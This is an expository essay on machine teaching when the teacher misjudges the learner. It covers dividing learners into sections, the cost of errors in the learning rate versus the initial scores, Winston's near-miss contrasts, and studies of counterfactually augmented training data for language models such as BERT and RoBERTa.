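Zhu, Liu and Lopes ask how a teacher should divide a mixed class into sections and teach each one separately to minimise the total number of examples across all sections.

In the simulation, the best division has 12 sections with one example each, so the total falls from 45 to 12. The labels rise with the strength of the penalty, and the section with the largest weights gets a label of about 10.5. The sections get wider as the weights increase, because a difference of 0.2 between two weights matters a lot when both are small and very little when both are near 10.

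Less careful divisions save fewer examples. When the teacher groups neighbouring learners into sections of equal size, the lowest total is 21 examples, with around 20 sections. Teaching every learner separately takes 1,000 examples, one for each. Assigning learners to sections at random works worst, because every section then contains nearly the full range of weights and needs nearly as many examples as the whole class.

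For the learners who estimate a mean, the best sections all have width 2√ε(σ₀²/σ² + 1), the largest spread that one example can handle. With equal variances and ε = 0.01 the width is 0.4, so a spread of 2 takes 5 sections with one example each, instead of 9 examples for a single class, and a spread of 20 takes 50 instead of 99. Stubborn learners, whose prior variance is small relative to the data variance, gain the most. When the prior variance is a tenth of the data variance, dividing a spread of 2 into sections reduces the number of examples from 90 to 10.

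Splitting the decision-stump learners by feature wouldn't reduce the total number of examples. The teacher would have k sections with two examples each, which adds up to the same 2k examples it needed to teach everyone together. Each learner, however, would see only two examples instead of 2k. To sort learners, the teacher must be able to tell them apart. With a single learner of unknown kind, an oblivious teacher has no way to find out which kind it is.

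### Which mistakes do most harm

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, by Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, compares several teacher mistakes within one model of the learner. This learner keeps a score for every rule and picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its score. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A contradiction halves the score if η is 0.5 and eliminates the rule if η is 1, as it does for a consistent learner. The teacher estimates the initial scores and η, then chooses the smallest set of examples that would bring the learner's expected error down to ε if those estimates were correct.

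Mistakes about the initial scores do limited damage. If the teacher's estimate of each score is never below the true value by more than a fraction δ₁, and never above it by more than a fraction δ₂, the learner's error is at most

ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁).

When every estimate is within 50% of the truth, the learner's error is at most three times what the teacher intended. When estimates may be off by up to 80%, it is at most nine times the intended error, so an intended error of 0.001 becomes at most 0.009.

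A mistake about the learning rate can be far worse. The proof uses a learner with only two rules, the target and a rule that is wrong about every item. Suppose the real learning rate is 0.5, the teacher believes it is 0.75, and the learner starts out favouring the wrong rule by 1,049 to 1. The teacher expects each example to divide these odds by four, so it stops after ten examples, when it calculates that the odds have fallen to about 1 to 1,000. But each example has only halved the odds, which are now about even, so the learner still picks the wrong rule about half the time.

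An error in the learning rate compounds because the rate enters the calculation again with every example, while the initial scores enter it only once. In this case, though, the teacher could have fixed the problem by continuing to twenty examples, which would have brought the odds down to the intended 1 in 1,000. If the teacher instead believes the rate is 0.5 when it is 0.75, it shows twenty examples where ten would do. Devidze and colleagues found in their experiments that most of the harm seemed to come from stopping at the wrong time, and less from choosing the wrong examples.

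They also consider two mistakes about the task itself. In the first, the teacher has labels for only some of the items. If these are a fair random sample, the learner's error stays low, but the teaching set can become much larger because the most useful items may be missing. In their illustration, two items near the boundary would teach the target, but a teacher who doesn't have them needs six others. In the second, the teacher's features are slightly off, so the teacher places every item a short distance from where the learner does. Some rules then give an item a different label from the one the teacher expects.

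Devidze and colleagues prove guarantees for both mistakes under two conditions. The problem must be smooth, meaning that moving the items a little changes only a few of the labels that any rule gives them, and the learning rate η must be below 1. For inaccurate features, the bound on the learner's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − η) for every label that changes. At η = 0.5, three changed labels multiply the bound by 8, and at η = 1 it is infinite. The guarantees therefore exclude the consistent learners of the classical theory, which eliminate a rule after one contradiction and can't recover if the contradiction was due to the teacher's mistake about the features.

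The guarantees can be weak even where they apply. For a teacher with limited labels, the bound on the learner's error includes the largest gap between a rule's true error and the teacher's estimate of it, divided by the target's share of the initial scores. With 67 equally likely rules, a gap of one percentage point adds 0.67 to the bound, making the bound almost useless.

Devidze and colleagues therefore also tested the four mistakes on real data, a set of 160 images of moths and butterflies, with 67 candidate rules and a learning rate of 0.5. The learner was simulated using the model described above. Teaching still worked well when the initial scores were up to 80% off, when the teacher had labels for only half of the images, or when the teacher's features contained added random noise. Only errors in the learning rate caused serious problems. Overestimating it left the learner with a high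 error, and underestimating it led to very large teaching sets.

The good result for inaccurate features covers a narrow kind of mistake. The teacher and the learner shared a feature space, except that noise moved every image by the same distance in a random direction. A learner that uses feature 2 when its teacher expects feature 1 has a different feature space, and the smoothness condition does not protect against that mismatch.

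### Why a wrong number costs less than a wrong class

The examples so far fall into two groups. The table's last column gives the size of the smallest teaching set that works for every possible learner.

| What the teacher doesn't know | Tolerance | Examples if it knew | Examples in one fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial guess, within a range of 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| The initial guess, within a range of 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 99 |
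| The ridge weight, between 0.1 and 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 45 |
| Which of 500 features the learner uses | none | 2 | 1,000 |
| Which one of 1,000 items the learner doubts | none | 1 | 1,000 |

In the first three rows, the number of examples needed grows steadily with the teacher's uncertainty, and stopping early leaves the learner only slightly further from the target. For instance, if the teacher knows the initial guess only to within a range of 2, showing eight examples instead of nine leaves the worst learner off by 0.11 instead of 0.1. In the last two rows, an example missing from the set leaves a particular mistake that no other examples can correct.

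The main reason is that repeating an example helps some learners but not others. A learner that averages numbers moves closer to 5 each time it sees a 5, whatever its initial guess, so the teacher can make up for not knowing that guess by repeating the example. A consistent learner gains nothing from seeing P1 a second time. It needs the one example that contradicts its current rule, and a teacher who doesn't know the learner's hypothesis class can't tell which example that is.

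Tolerance also accounts for part of the difference. The counts for the averaging learners have √ε in the denominator, so they grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks, and no finite set can exactly teach two ridge learners with different weights. Accepting a single wrong item, however, makes the cases in the last two rows easy. If we required exactness everywhere, getting the number wrong would look like the worse mistake.

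The gentler results also assume that the teacher's uncertainty includes the truth. The ranges in the first three rows contain the learner's real guess or weight, and the bound for wrong initial scores holds only if the teacher gives some weight to every rule the learner might hold. If the teacher gives a rule a hundredth of its true score, and each contradiction halves the learner's score for that rule, about seven more contradicting examples make up the difference. If the teacher gives the rule no weight, δ₁ is 1 and the bound is infinite. The teacher has left the rule out of its assumed class, so it has no reason to show any example that contradicts the rule.

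The formula for the averaging learners has a similar limit, set by the learner's prior variance σ₀². As σ₀² approaches zero, the learner gives more weight to its initial guess, and the number of examples needed to teach it grows without bound. At zero, the data have no effect, so no set of examples can move the learner to a different target.

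## Why single-feature contrasts lose their efficiency

A single-feature contrast is a pair of examples that differ in only one feature and have different labels, so the learner can infer that this feature is responsible. The negative example is called a near miss. Choosing such pairs seems to require no theory of the learner, and they teach very efficiently when the teacher and learner describe things in the same features. But that efficiency depends on all other features being equal, and a teacher can ensure this only for the features it knows about.

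### Winston's arches

Patrick Winston introduced the near miss in *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), his doctoral thesis at MIT. His program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks. It turned each scene into a network, with nodes for the blocks and links for relations such as one block supporting or touching another. Winston built these relations in, so the program did not have to discover them.

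Marvin Minsky, who supervised the thesis, and Seymour Papert describe a four-scene lesson in *Vision and Description*. The first scene shows two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and the teacher tells the program this is an arch. In the second, the uprights touch, and the teacher says this is not an arch. The program compares the two networks, finds a contact relation in the new one, and marks contact as forbidden. The third scene lacks the support relations and is not an arch either, so the program marks support as required. The fourth is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program searches its memory for the smallest category that includes both shapes, finds "prism", and ends up with a reasonable definition of an arch as a prism on two upright blocks that do not touch.

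Winston's lecture *Learning* (MIT OpenCourseWare) explains why each near miss teaches something definite. A near miss differs from the program's current model in only one kind of relation, so that relation must matter. The two are close in the network that describes the blocks, though the pictures may look quite different. The network also leaves out the blocks' heights, material and surface blemishes, so none of these can be an alternative explanation for the label.

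What the program learns therefore depends heavily on the concepts it starts with. In another lesson that Minsky and Papert describe, the program is shown columns of three blocks and then one of four. The only category in its memory that includes both three and four is "integer", so it generalizes to columns of any number of blocks. Minsky and Papert also warn that showing the examples in the wrong order could put the program "irreparably off the track". Winston says more generally that either the teacher or the student must know something about the other for any learning to take place. This was easy to arrange in his own experiments because he had written the learning program himself.

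### Four examples for a rule with two conditions

The same method teaches conjunctions, which are rules that require certain features to have certain values and ignore the rest. Suppose that each item has n features with values 0 or 1, and that the target requires particular values for r of them. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, give the number of examples that teaches such a rule, which they credit to Goldman and Kearns:

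min(r + 2, n + 1).

With six features and a target that requires the first two to be 1, four examples are enough:

| Item | Label | What it eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| 110000 | positive | Rules that require a 0 in either of the first two places or a 1 in any of the last four |
| 111111 | positive | Rules that require a 0 in any of the last four places |
| 010000 | negative | Rules that do not require the first feature |
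| 100000 | negative | Rules that do not require the second feature |

For each of the six features, a rule can require a 0, require a 1 or ignore the feature, so there are 3⁶ = 729 conjunctions, not counting the one that no item satisfies. The two positives differ in every irrelevant feature and leave only four rules, as 0100 and 0111 did in the earlier bit-string example. The near misses eliminate all of these but the target.

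Every relevant feature needs its own near miss, because a rule that drops one requirement differs from the target only on items that break that requirement and meet all the others. No item can do this for two features. If every feature is relevant, the teacher has no irrelevant features to vary between the positives and needs only one positive, so the count never exceeds n + 1.

Cakmak and Thomaz compare this with random examples. By a standard bound, a consistent learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching an error of at most ε after

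(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples. For six features, an error of 0.10 and a probability of 0.95, this comes to 96. A teacher needs at most seven and leaves no error at all. A learner that asks for the labels of items it picks itself needs somewhere between 10 and 64.

The figure of 96 exaggerates the teacher's advantage, because six binary features allow only 64 different items, and a teacher with no plan could show them all. The bound is loose in a case this small because it has to hold for any distribution of items. With 100 features, the bound rises to 1,129 random examples, and there are far too many items to show them all. A teacher still needs four examples to teach a rule with two conditions, because the count depends only on the number of relevant features.

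### What the learner sees change

Now suppose the learner describes the same items with different features. The teacher still changes one of its own features at a time and holds the rest fixed, but each change may alter several of the learner's features at once.

If the geologist's rule depends on whether a rock is rich in quartz, she picks two rocks that, on her list of minerals, differ only in quartz. Her students see colour, shine, weight and texture rather than minerals, so what they can infer from the pair depends on how many of those features differ between the two rocks.

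If exactly one feature the student sees has changed, the pair works as well as before. A student who sees that the two rocks differ only in paleness can infer that paleness matters. This rule differs from the geologist's, but it gives the right labels wherever paleness and quartz occur together.

If several features changed, the student can infer only that at least one of them matters. The pair still eliminates every single-feature rule about a feature that stayed the same, but it doesn't show which of the changed features matters. If none changed, the student sees two identical rocks with different labels, which no rule in the student's class can fit.

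The geologist can't tell how many of her students' features differ within a pair, though the students can, because all three pairs look like single-feature contrasts on her list. The number can easily change from one learner to another. Pushing an arch's uprights together adds a contact relation to Winston's network. A learner that worked from measurements would register a narrower base, a longer overhang at each end of the top block and less open space underneath, and it could base its rule on any of these.

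### How many pairs it takes to remove the rivals

Suppose, for example, that the learner considers one rule for each of its features, "positive if this feature is present", and no others. If its features match the teacher's, one pair of examples is enough to identify the correct rule, however many features there are, because only one feature is present in the positive example and absent from the negative one.

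Suppose instead that 33 of the learner's features moved in this way, the right one and 32 rivals. The teacher makes the same change again on a fresh background, meaning a new pair of items whose other features differ from those of the first pair. The right feature moves as before. A rival survives only if it moves the same way again, and is once more present in the positive example and absent from the negative one. If each rival does this with probability q every time, the expected number that survive k further pairs is

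32 · qᵏ.

Once this number is below 0.05, the chance that any rival is left is below 5%.

| Chance q that a rival moves the same way again | Further pairs | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 62 | 126 |
| 0.99 | 643 | 1,288 |
| 1 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The number of rivals matters much less than q. Raising the number of rivals from 32 to 3,200 increases the number of further pairs the teacher needs from 10 to 16 when q is 0.5, and from 62 to 106 when q is 0.9.

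Real features would not all have the same q, and the ones with the highest q determine how many pairs are needed. Suppose 31 of the rivals have a q of 0.5 and one has a q of 0.9. The average is about 0.51, and a teacher who used it would stop after 10 further pairs, when the rival with a q of 0.9 still has a 35% chance of surviving. Getting the expected number of survivors below 0.05 takes 29 pairs, almost entirely because of that one feature.

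Repeating the original pair adds nothing, because all 32 rivals would move the same way again. Changing the background doesn't help either if the new one differs on the teacher's list but looks the same to the learner. For example, a geologist may vary the trace minerals from pair to pair, but students who can't detect those minerals will see what looks like the same two rocks each time.

A teacher who knew the rivals, and could find items with any combination of the learner's features, would need only one further example, a positive item that has the right feature and none of the 32 others. So not knowing the learner's features is why the teacher needs the 10 or 62 further pairs.

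A surviving rival rule does harm when two features always occur together in the lesson but not where the learner later uses its rule. If paleness went with quartz in every rock a student would ever meet, "pale" and "rich in quartz" would give the same labels, and nobody would need to separate them. But the two could easily go together in a teaching collection from a single quarry and not elsewhere, and adding more rocks from the same quarry would not fix this.

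### Conjunctions and features that move together

A learner that considers conjunctions has a further choice to make, because it can require more than one of the features that moved. Suppose that quartz makes a rock both pale and shiny, and that these two features always move together in the geologist's examples. Three rules then fit everything she shows:

| Rock | "Pale" | "Shiny" | "Pale and shiny" |
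|---|---|---|---|
| Pale and shiny | positive | positive | positive |
| Dark and dull | negative | negative | negative |
| Pale and dull | positive | negative | negative |
| Dark and shiny | negative | positive | negative |

Her examples all come from the first two rows, where the rules agree. If the right rule for the students is "pale", one pale, dull rock would be enough to teach it. If the right rule is "pale and shiny", she needs both a pale, dull rock and a dark, shiny one. She can't tell from her list of minerals that she should look for either.

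*What Direct Instruction is*, an essay about a method of classroom teaching, gives an everyday example of this. Someone shown blue eggs as examples of a made-up word and red cubes as non-examples can't tell whether the word means blue, egg-shaped or both, or whether it depends on how much vanadium ore the object contains. The essay recommends positive examples that share only the intended quality. This is good advice, but a teacher can only check for other shared qualities that it has thought of.

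The ambiguity multiplies as rules get longer. If s learner features always change together, any of their 2ˢ − 1 non-empty subsets could be the requirement. If the teacher's rule has r conditions, and each corresponds to s such features, then (2ˢ − 1)ʳ rules are consistent with the whole teaching set. With three conditions, that is 27 rules when s = 2 and 343 when s = 3.

The two positives differ in every irrelevant feature on the teacher's list, but the learner may also consider features that aren't on the list. Suppose it has 100 of these, all unrelated to the rule and each as likely to be 0 as 1. The two positives will agree on about 50 of them by chance, and the learner can't exclude a rule that requires any of those 50 values. More near misses don't help, because a rule with an extra requirement rejects every negative item that the target rejects. Only another positive can remove a needless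 requirement, and each one removes about half of those that remain. The teacher needs 12 positives instead of 2 to bring the expected number of needless requirements below 0.05.

These unlisted features also affect how the teacher should build its near misses. With matched features, a near miss can have any values on the irrelevant features, because the two positives have already ruled those out. With unlisted features this is risky, because if the near miss lacks something the positives happened to share, the learner can attribute the negative label to its absence. The teacher therefore does best to keep the background the same within a pair and change it between pairs.

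### Mixing contrasts with ordinary examples

The obvious remedy is to vary the background, which reduces efficiency by the amounts given above. This rules out a wrong feature only if that feature sometimes varies independently of the right one. But the two may always vary together only because of how the teacher makes its pairs.

Suppose a teacher edits photographs to add or remove one detail, and adding it always alters the sharpness, the brightness and 30 other features that the learner records. The edit has the same effect on every background, so q is 1 and contrasts will never remove these 32 rivals. In unedited photographs, the same features may be independent of the label. If they are, and each is present in half of the photographs, any one rival will match an unrelated positive and negative with probability 1/4. Five such pairs are then enough to bring the expected number of surviving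 rivals below 0.05.

Changing many features at once therefore works where changing one does not, but it would be a poor way to start. Isolating the right feature out of 1,000 would take eight ordinary pairs, or 16 examples, while a clean contrast does it with two examples. A teacher who doesn't know whether its contrasts are clean can start with one contrast and then use ordinary pairs. The contrast reduces the 999 rivals to 32, and five ordinary pairs remove those, for a total of 12 examples.

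This calculation is for single-feature rules and assumes that the rivals are unrelated to the label in ordinary photographs. That assumption would fail for paleness and quartz, which go together in ordinary rocks. With conjunctions, a negative item that breaks two requirements eliminates only the rules that include neither of them, so it can't show that both are necessary. The teacher can change the irrelevant features freely but should still break the requirements one at a time.

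### Naming the feature

A teacher who can talk may not need the pairs. The geologist could just say that quartz is what matters. Minsky and Papert estimate that a child learns to walk on stilts in perhaps fifteen minutes, but in five if someone tells the child to keep pulling the stilts up. They give no data, though most people who have taught will find the estimate believable.

A name helps to the extent that learners can connect it with one of their own features. A student who has handled quartz can do this and needs no further teaching, but one who has only heard that quartz is "the pale, shiny stuff" still has the same three rules.

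Pointing works in a similar way. Suppose the teacher circles part of a photograph, and 28 of the 32 rivals depend on things outside the circle. The learner can drop those 28 at once. For the other four, the teacher still needs 42 further pairs when q is 0.9, compared with 62 for all 32, and no number of pairs is enough when q is 1. Removing most of the rivals reduces the number of pairs by only a third because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of rivals.

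### Letting the learner ask

The learner knows which of its features changed, so it could choose the next item itself. If it can find items that have about half of the remaining candidate features, a binary search narrows 33 rules to one in at most six questions. The teacher only has to label the items correctly, without knowing the learner's features. But if two features are either both present or both absent in every item the learner can find, its questions can't distinguish them any better than the teacher's examples did.

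Learners can also pick their own near misses. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* describes a program called ALIGN that searches a set of labelled examples for negatives that closely resemble its positives. On hand-drawn sketches and on concepts from the maps of a strategy game, it did better than a method that only generalised from similar examples. ALIGN measures similarity using its own descriptions of the examples, so its near misses are close to the positives in the features it uses.

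A learner could also ask a question and receive a contrast along with the answer. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) study this arrangement in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*. In one version of their model, the learner asks for an item's label and also receives the nearest item with the opposite label, where distance is the number of features in which two items differ.

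For conjunctions that only require features to be present, the learner needs just one question. It asks about the item with no features and receives as a contrast the nearest positive item, which has exactly the features the rule requires. Without contrasts, a learner with m features needs m questions.

Adding one feature can remove this advantage. Mansouri and colleagues give every item an extra feature that leaves the label unchanged when set to 0 and reverses it when set to 1. Changing only that feature therefore always changes the label. Whatever item the learner asks about, the teacher can return the same item with the extra feature changed. The learner gains no new information from this, and the count goes back to m. They call this a toy example and concede that the resulting class is somewhat unnatural.

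They find the same failure in less contrived classes. Parity rules, which are positive when an odd number of the features on some list are present, need at least m − 1 questions even with contrasts. The failure is worse for decision lists, which apply a series of tests in order, such as "if feature 3 is present, positive; otherwise, if feature 7 is absent, negative", and end with a default label. If the label changes at most once along the list, two questions with contrasts identify the rule. If it can change twice, the learner may need at least 2^(m−2) − 1 questions, which is 1,023 for 12 features.

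The savings also require the learner to know how the teacher picks the contrast. The learner then discards any rule under which some other item would have been the nearest contrast, even if the rule agrees with every label so far. If the teacher measures nearness in different features from the learner, the learner can discard the right rule.

Suppose the learner has three features and the target requires the first two. The learner asks about 000, and the nearest positive item in its own features is 110. The teacher shares the first two features, but its third records whether the learner's second and third features differ. The teacher therefore describes the learner's 110 as 111, three changes from 000, and the learner's 111 as 110, two changes away. It returns the learner's 111 as the nearest contrast. The learner assumes this item is nearest in its own features and concludes that the rule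 requires all three, even though every label it received was correct. If it had used only the labels, seven of the eight possible rules would remain, including the right one.

Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the learner knows exactly how the teacher picks contrasts is often unrealistic. They consider the assumption realistic in program synthesis, where software writes a program and a checker returns a counterexample whenever the program is wrong. The same people design both the software and the checker, much as Winston did with his arches. Mansouri and colleagues suggest extending their model to a learner whose notion of the contrasts is only similar to the teacher's.

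### Choosing contrasts for a learner whose questions are predictable

Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, look at the same exchange from the teacher's side. In each round the learner asks about an item, and the teacher gives its label and adds another labelled example. The learner has a finite hypothesis class and keeps track of its version space. The teacher knows the learner's fixed rule for choosing questions, so it can predict the learner's next question after any example it might add. Usually the teacher has to pick the example from a set that depends on the question, such as items that resemble the queried item but have a different label.

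If the teacher plans perfectly and can add any item, the total number of examples lies between the teaching dimension and twice that number. The upper limit holds because the teacher can ignore the learner's questions and show its ordinary teaching set one example per round, while the learner adds one question per round. An active learner working alone may need more examples than the teaching dimension, by a factor as large as the logarithm of the number of rules.

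Perfect planning is hard to compute because each added example changes the learner's later questions. Wang and colleagues analyse a greedy teacher, which adds whichever permitted example eliminates the most rules in the current round. They prove an upper bound on the number of examples this teacher needs, and the bound rises in proportion to how much the restriction on contrasts weakens the teacher's best choice. They also construct a case in which the greedy teacher needs on the order of √n times as many examples as the perfect planner, where n is the number of rules. For a class of 10,000 rules, that factor is around 100.

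Wang and colleagues give a better guarantee for learners that always ask the question that splits the remaining rules most evenly. If the class also meets two structural conditions, the number of examples such a learner needs with a greedy teacher exceeds the optimum by at most a factor that depends on those conditions, on the restriction, and on the square of the logarithm of the number of rules. But they also describe a case in which such a learner needs more examples with the greedy teacher's help than without it.

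Their simulations used 200 synthetic pictures of wasps and weevils and 160 photographs of butterflies and moths, with each picture reduced to two numbers. The cost was always lowest with a greedy teacher that could add any picture. When the teacher could only add pictures from a small set of those closest to the one the learner had asked about but with a different label, the learner usually did worse than it did alone. The same happened when the teacher could only choose among the most distant pictures with the same label. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the restriction, which often left only contrasts that added little information to the answer the learner had already received. The teacher clearly helped when it could choose from a larger set that combined both kinds of contrast.

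In these simulations, the teacher and the learner used the same two numbers to describe each picture, and the teacher had the full list of the learner's rules. A greedy teacher that knew only its own features would have the wrong list. In the example with 33 moving features, it would count one surviving rule after the first pair and stop teaching, while the learner still had 33 rules.

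## Contrast pairs in the training data of language models

Research on language models has tested single-feature contrasts in practice on a large scale. In the usual experiment, people edit a text just enough to change its correct label, and a model trains on both versions. Researchers call such data counterfactually augmented. The editors think in terms of opinions, people and events, but the model uses features it has learned from text, and nobody can list all of those features. An edit that changes one thing in the editor's terms may therefore change several of the model's features.

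### Reviews with the opinion reversed

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to revise film reviews. The editors had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each.

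The table gives the accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained language model, after training on this set or on the same number of unedited reviews.

| Training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

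Adding the edited reviews to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy slightly on ordinary film reviews and raised it by three to five points on text from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on the three outside sources, and the models trained on the augmented data did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Simpler models improved most on the edited reviews. A support vector machine trained on 3,400 originals classified 54.3% of the edited reviews correctly, barely better than guessing, and 87.3% after training on the augmented set.

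The weights of the simpler models suggest a reason. After training on the originals alone, these models gave "romantic" a positive weight and "horror" a negative one. The editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the augmented set a horror film's review appears once with each label. The word "horror" then no longer predicts the label, and its weight shrinks. The editors did this without knowing that the models had been using genre.

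An editor can reverse a review's sentiment in many ways, but each pair shows the model only one. Kaushik and colleagues gave every review to two editors and compared where they changed the text. These positions overlapped by about 26% on average and by 16% for the longest reviews.

### Inference data of equal size

Kaushik and colleagues also edited data for natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They started with about 1,670 pairs and had editors rewrite each premise in two ways and each hypothesis in two ways. This gave four revisions of each original pair, and 8,300 pairs in all.

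In ordinary inference data, a model can often predict the label without the premise. A small network given only the hypotheses was 60% accurate after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. Training on the augmented pairs reduced its accuracy to 44%, because the same hypothesis now appeared with three different premises and three different labels. BERT, which was given both sentences, scored 67.1% on edited pairs after training on the augmented set, compared with 55.4% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 64.3% after training on 500,000.

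This is an impressive saving, but the same editing process had produced the test pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) checked for a benefit on data produced differently. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pretrained on more text, on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on 8,300 ordinary ones, or on the 1,700 originals alone, and tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset that draws its premises from ten other sources of text.

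Training on the augmented pairs worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety may explain this. The augmented set contained about 42,000 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,000 in the ordinary set, because an edited sentence repeats most of the original. They also argue that if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

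### Useful features that nobody edited

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for these uneven results. Suppose the premise says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This entails the hypothesis that the two children near her are eating something. If an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, the premise contradicts it.

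The two hypotheses differ only in the verb, so a model that weighs words by how often they occur with each label relies entirely on the verb. The words "two", "children" and "near" occur once with each label, so their weights fall to zero. If a later hypothesis is that *three* children are eating something, the number makes it false, but the model has learned to ignore numbers.

This is the same cancellation that removed "horror" from the film reviews. It affects any feature the editors leave unchanged, whether useless or essential.

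Joshi and He prove that this can make edits worse than no edits, using a linear model with two groups of features. Useful features keep the same relation to the label everywhere, while spurious ones are related to it only in the training data. In their example the two groups are equally strong, where strength means the squared length of the vector of feature averages. Let a be the share of the useful strength that lies in the edited features. The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model that ignores spurious features, and it works out as

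- 1/6 without edits
- (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with edits.

If the editors change every useful feature, a is 1 and the error disappears. If they change only a quarter of the useful strength, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for a model that saw no edits. Joshi and He state that edits are harmful when a is below about 0.77, but the assumptions they list give a threshold of 0.5.

To look for the effect in practice, they sorted the edited inference pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type separately. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

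| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

A model trained on insertions gained four points on insertions but lost 14 on negation. Training on word swaps improved performance on other word swaps and reduced it on every other type of edit. Training on phrase replacements worked better than the other two on unfamiliar edits, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of the category, because replacing a phrase can include swapping a word.

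These scores show that training on one type of edit can reduce accuracy on another. It is reasonable to infer that the model has stopped using the unedited features, since the proof predicts this pattern. But Joshi and He did not measure which features the model relied on, and the proof covers only a linear model.

Results were better on a second dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each training set had 9,427 examples, 683 of them edited. Training with word swaps gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary data for all five types of edit in the test, by almost ten points on numbers, and phrase replacements also helped on all five. Only training with negation edits lowered accuracy, by two or three points on word swaps and phrase replacements. These losses may have been small because over 90% of the training examples were not edits of the chosen type, so the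 model could still learn other useful features from them.

If missing features are the problem, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He kept the inference set at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose as the variety increased. Adding more edits of the usual mixture helped less. The augmented inference data beat ordinary data below about 2,000 examples, but ordinary data did better above that. For the yes-or-no questions, accuracy on outside data fell as the number of edited examples grew.

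The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on the augmented data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a model with better pretraining can learn from ordinary examples most of what it would learn from the edits.

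Editors can also get more variety by changing more of the text. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews, keeping them similar to the originals but changing more than a minimal edit would. Training on these pairs improved sentiment classification on both in-domain and out-of-domain data, and in some settings it worked better than training on hand-edited pairs. This fits the case for changing the background between pairs, although the rewrites also differ from minimal edits in other ways, such as sounding more natural.

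### Habits of the editors

People who edit thousands of sentences fall into habits, and a model can learn these habits too. The easiest way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is to add "not". If most editors do this, "not" becomes a sign of contradiction, even though a sentence containing it can just as well be true.

Huang and colleagues found the first indication of this. One of their tests added the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. The model trained on augmented pairs did worse on this test than both the model trained on ordinary pairs and the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues speculated that the edits in the augmented pairs had strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction.

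Joshi and He found that contradictions were already the majority among the original hypotheses containing a negation word, and that the edits increased their share. Accuracy on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions was correspondingly lower after augmented training (55.7%) than after ordinary training (63.3%).

The edits also strengthened a link between entailment and hypotheses that take nearly all their words from the premise. It is unclear whether this changed the models' behavior, because both scored below 10% on the test designed to detect it.

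Edited texts can carry other traces of their origin. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish original film reviews from revised ones, and it did so with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They were concerned that a model might learn to treat the two kinds of text differently. The result shows that a model could, but not that their sentiment classifiers did. On the inference data, BERT was at most three percentage points more accurate than always guessing "revised".

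### Pairs written by newer models

Language models can now write the edits, which removes most of the labour. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) edit texts in six languages, then used the pairs to train a multilingual version of BERT. When the training data covered all six languages, the edits improved accuracy in 22 of 36 comparisons. Accuracy rose in every English comparison, by one to four points, but fell in every Swahili one, by as much as eight. The baseline was training on the original texts alone, so the gains don't show that an edit helps more than an additional ordinary example would.

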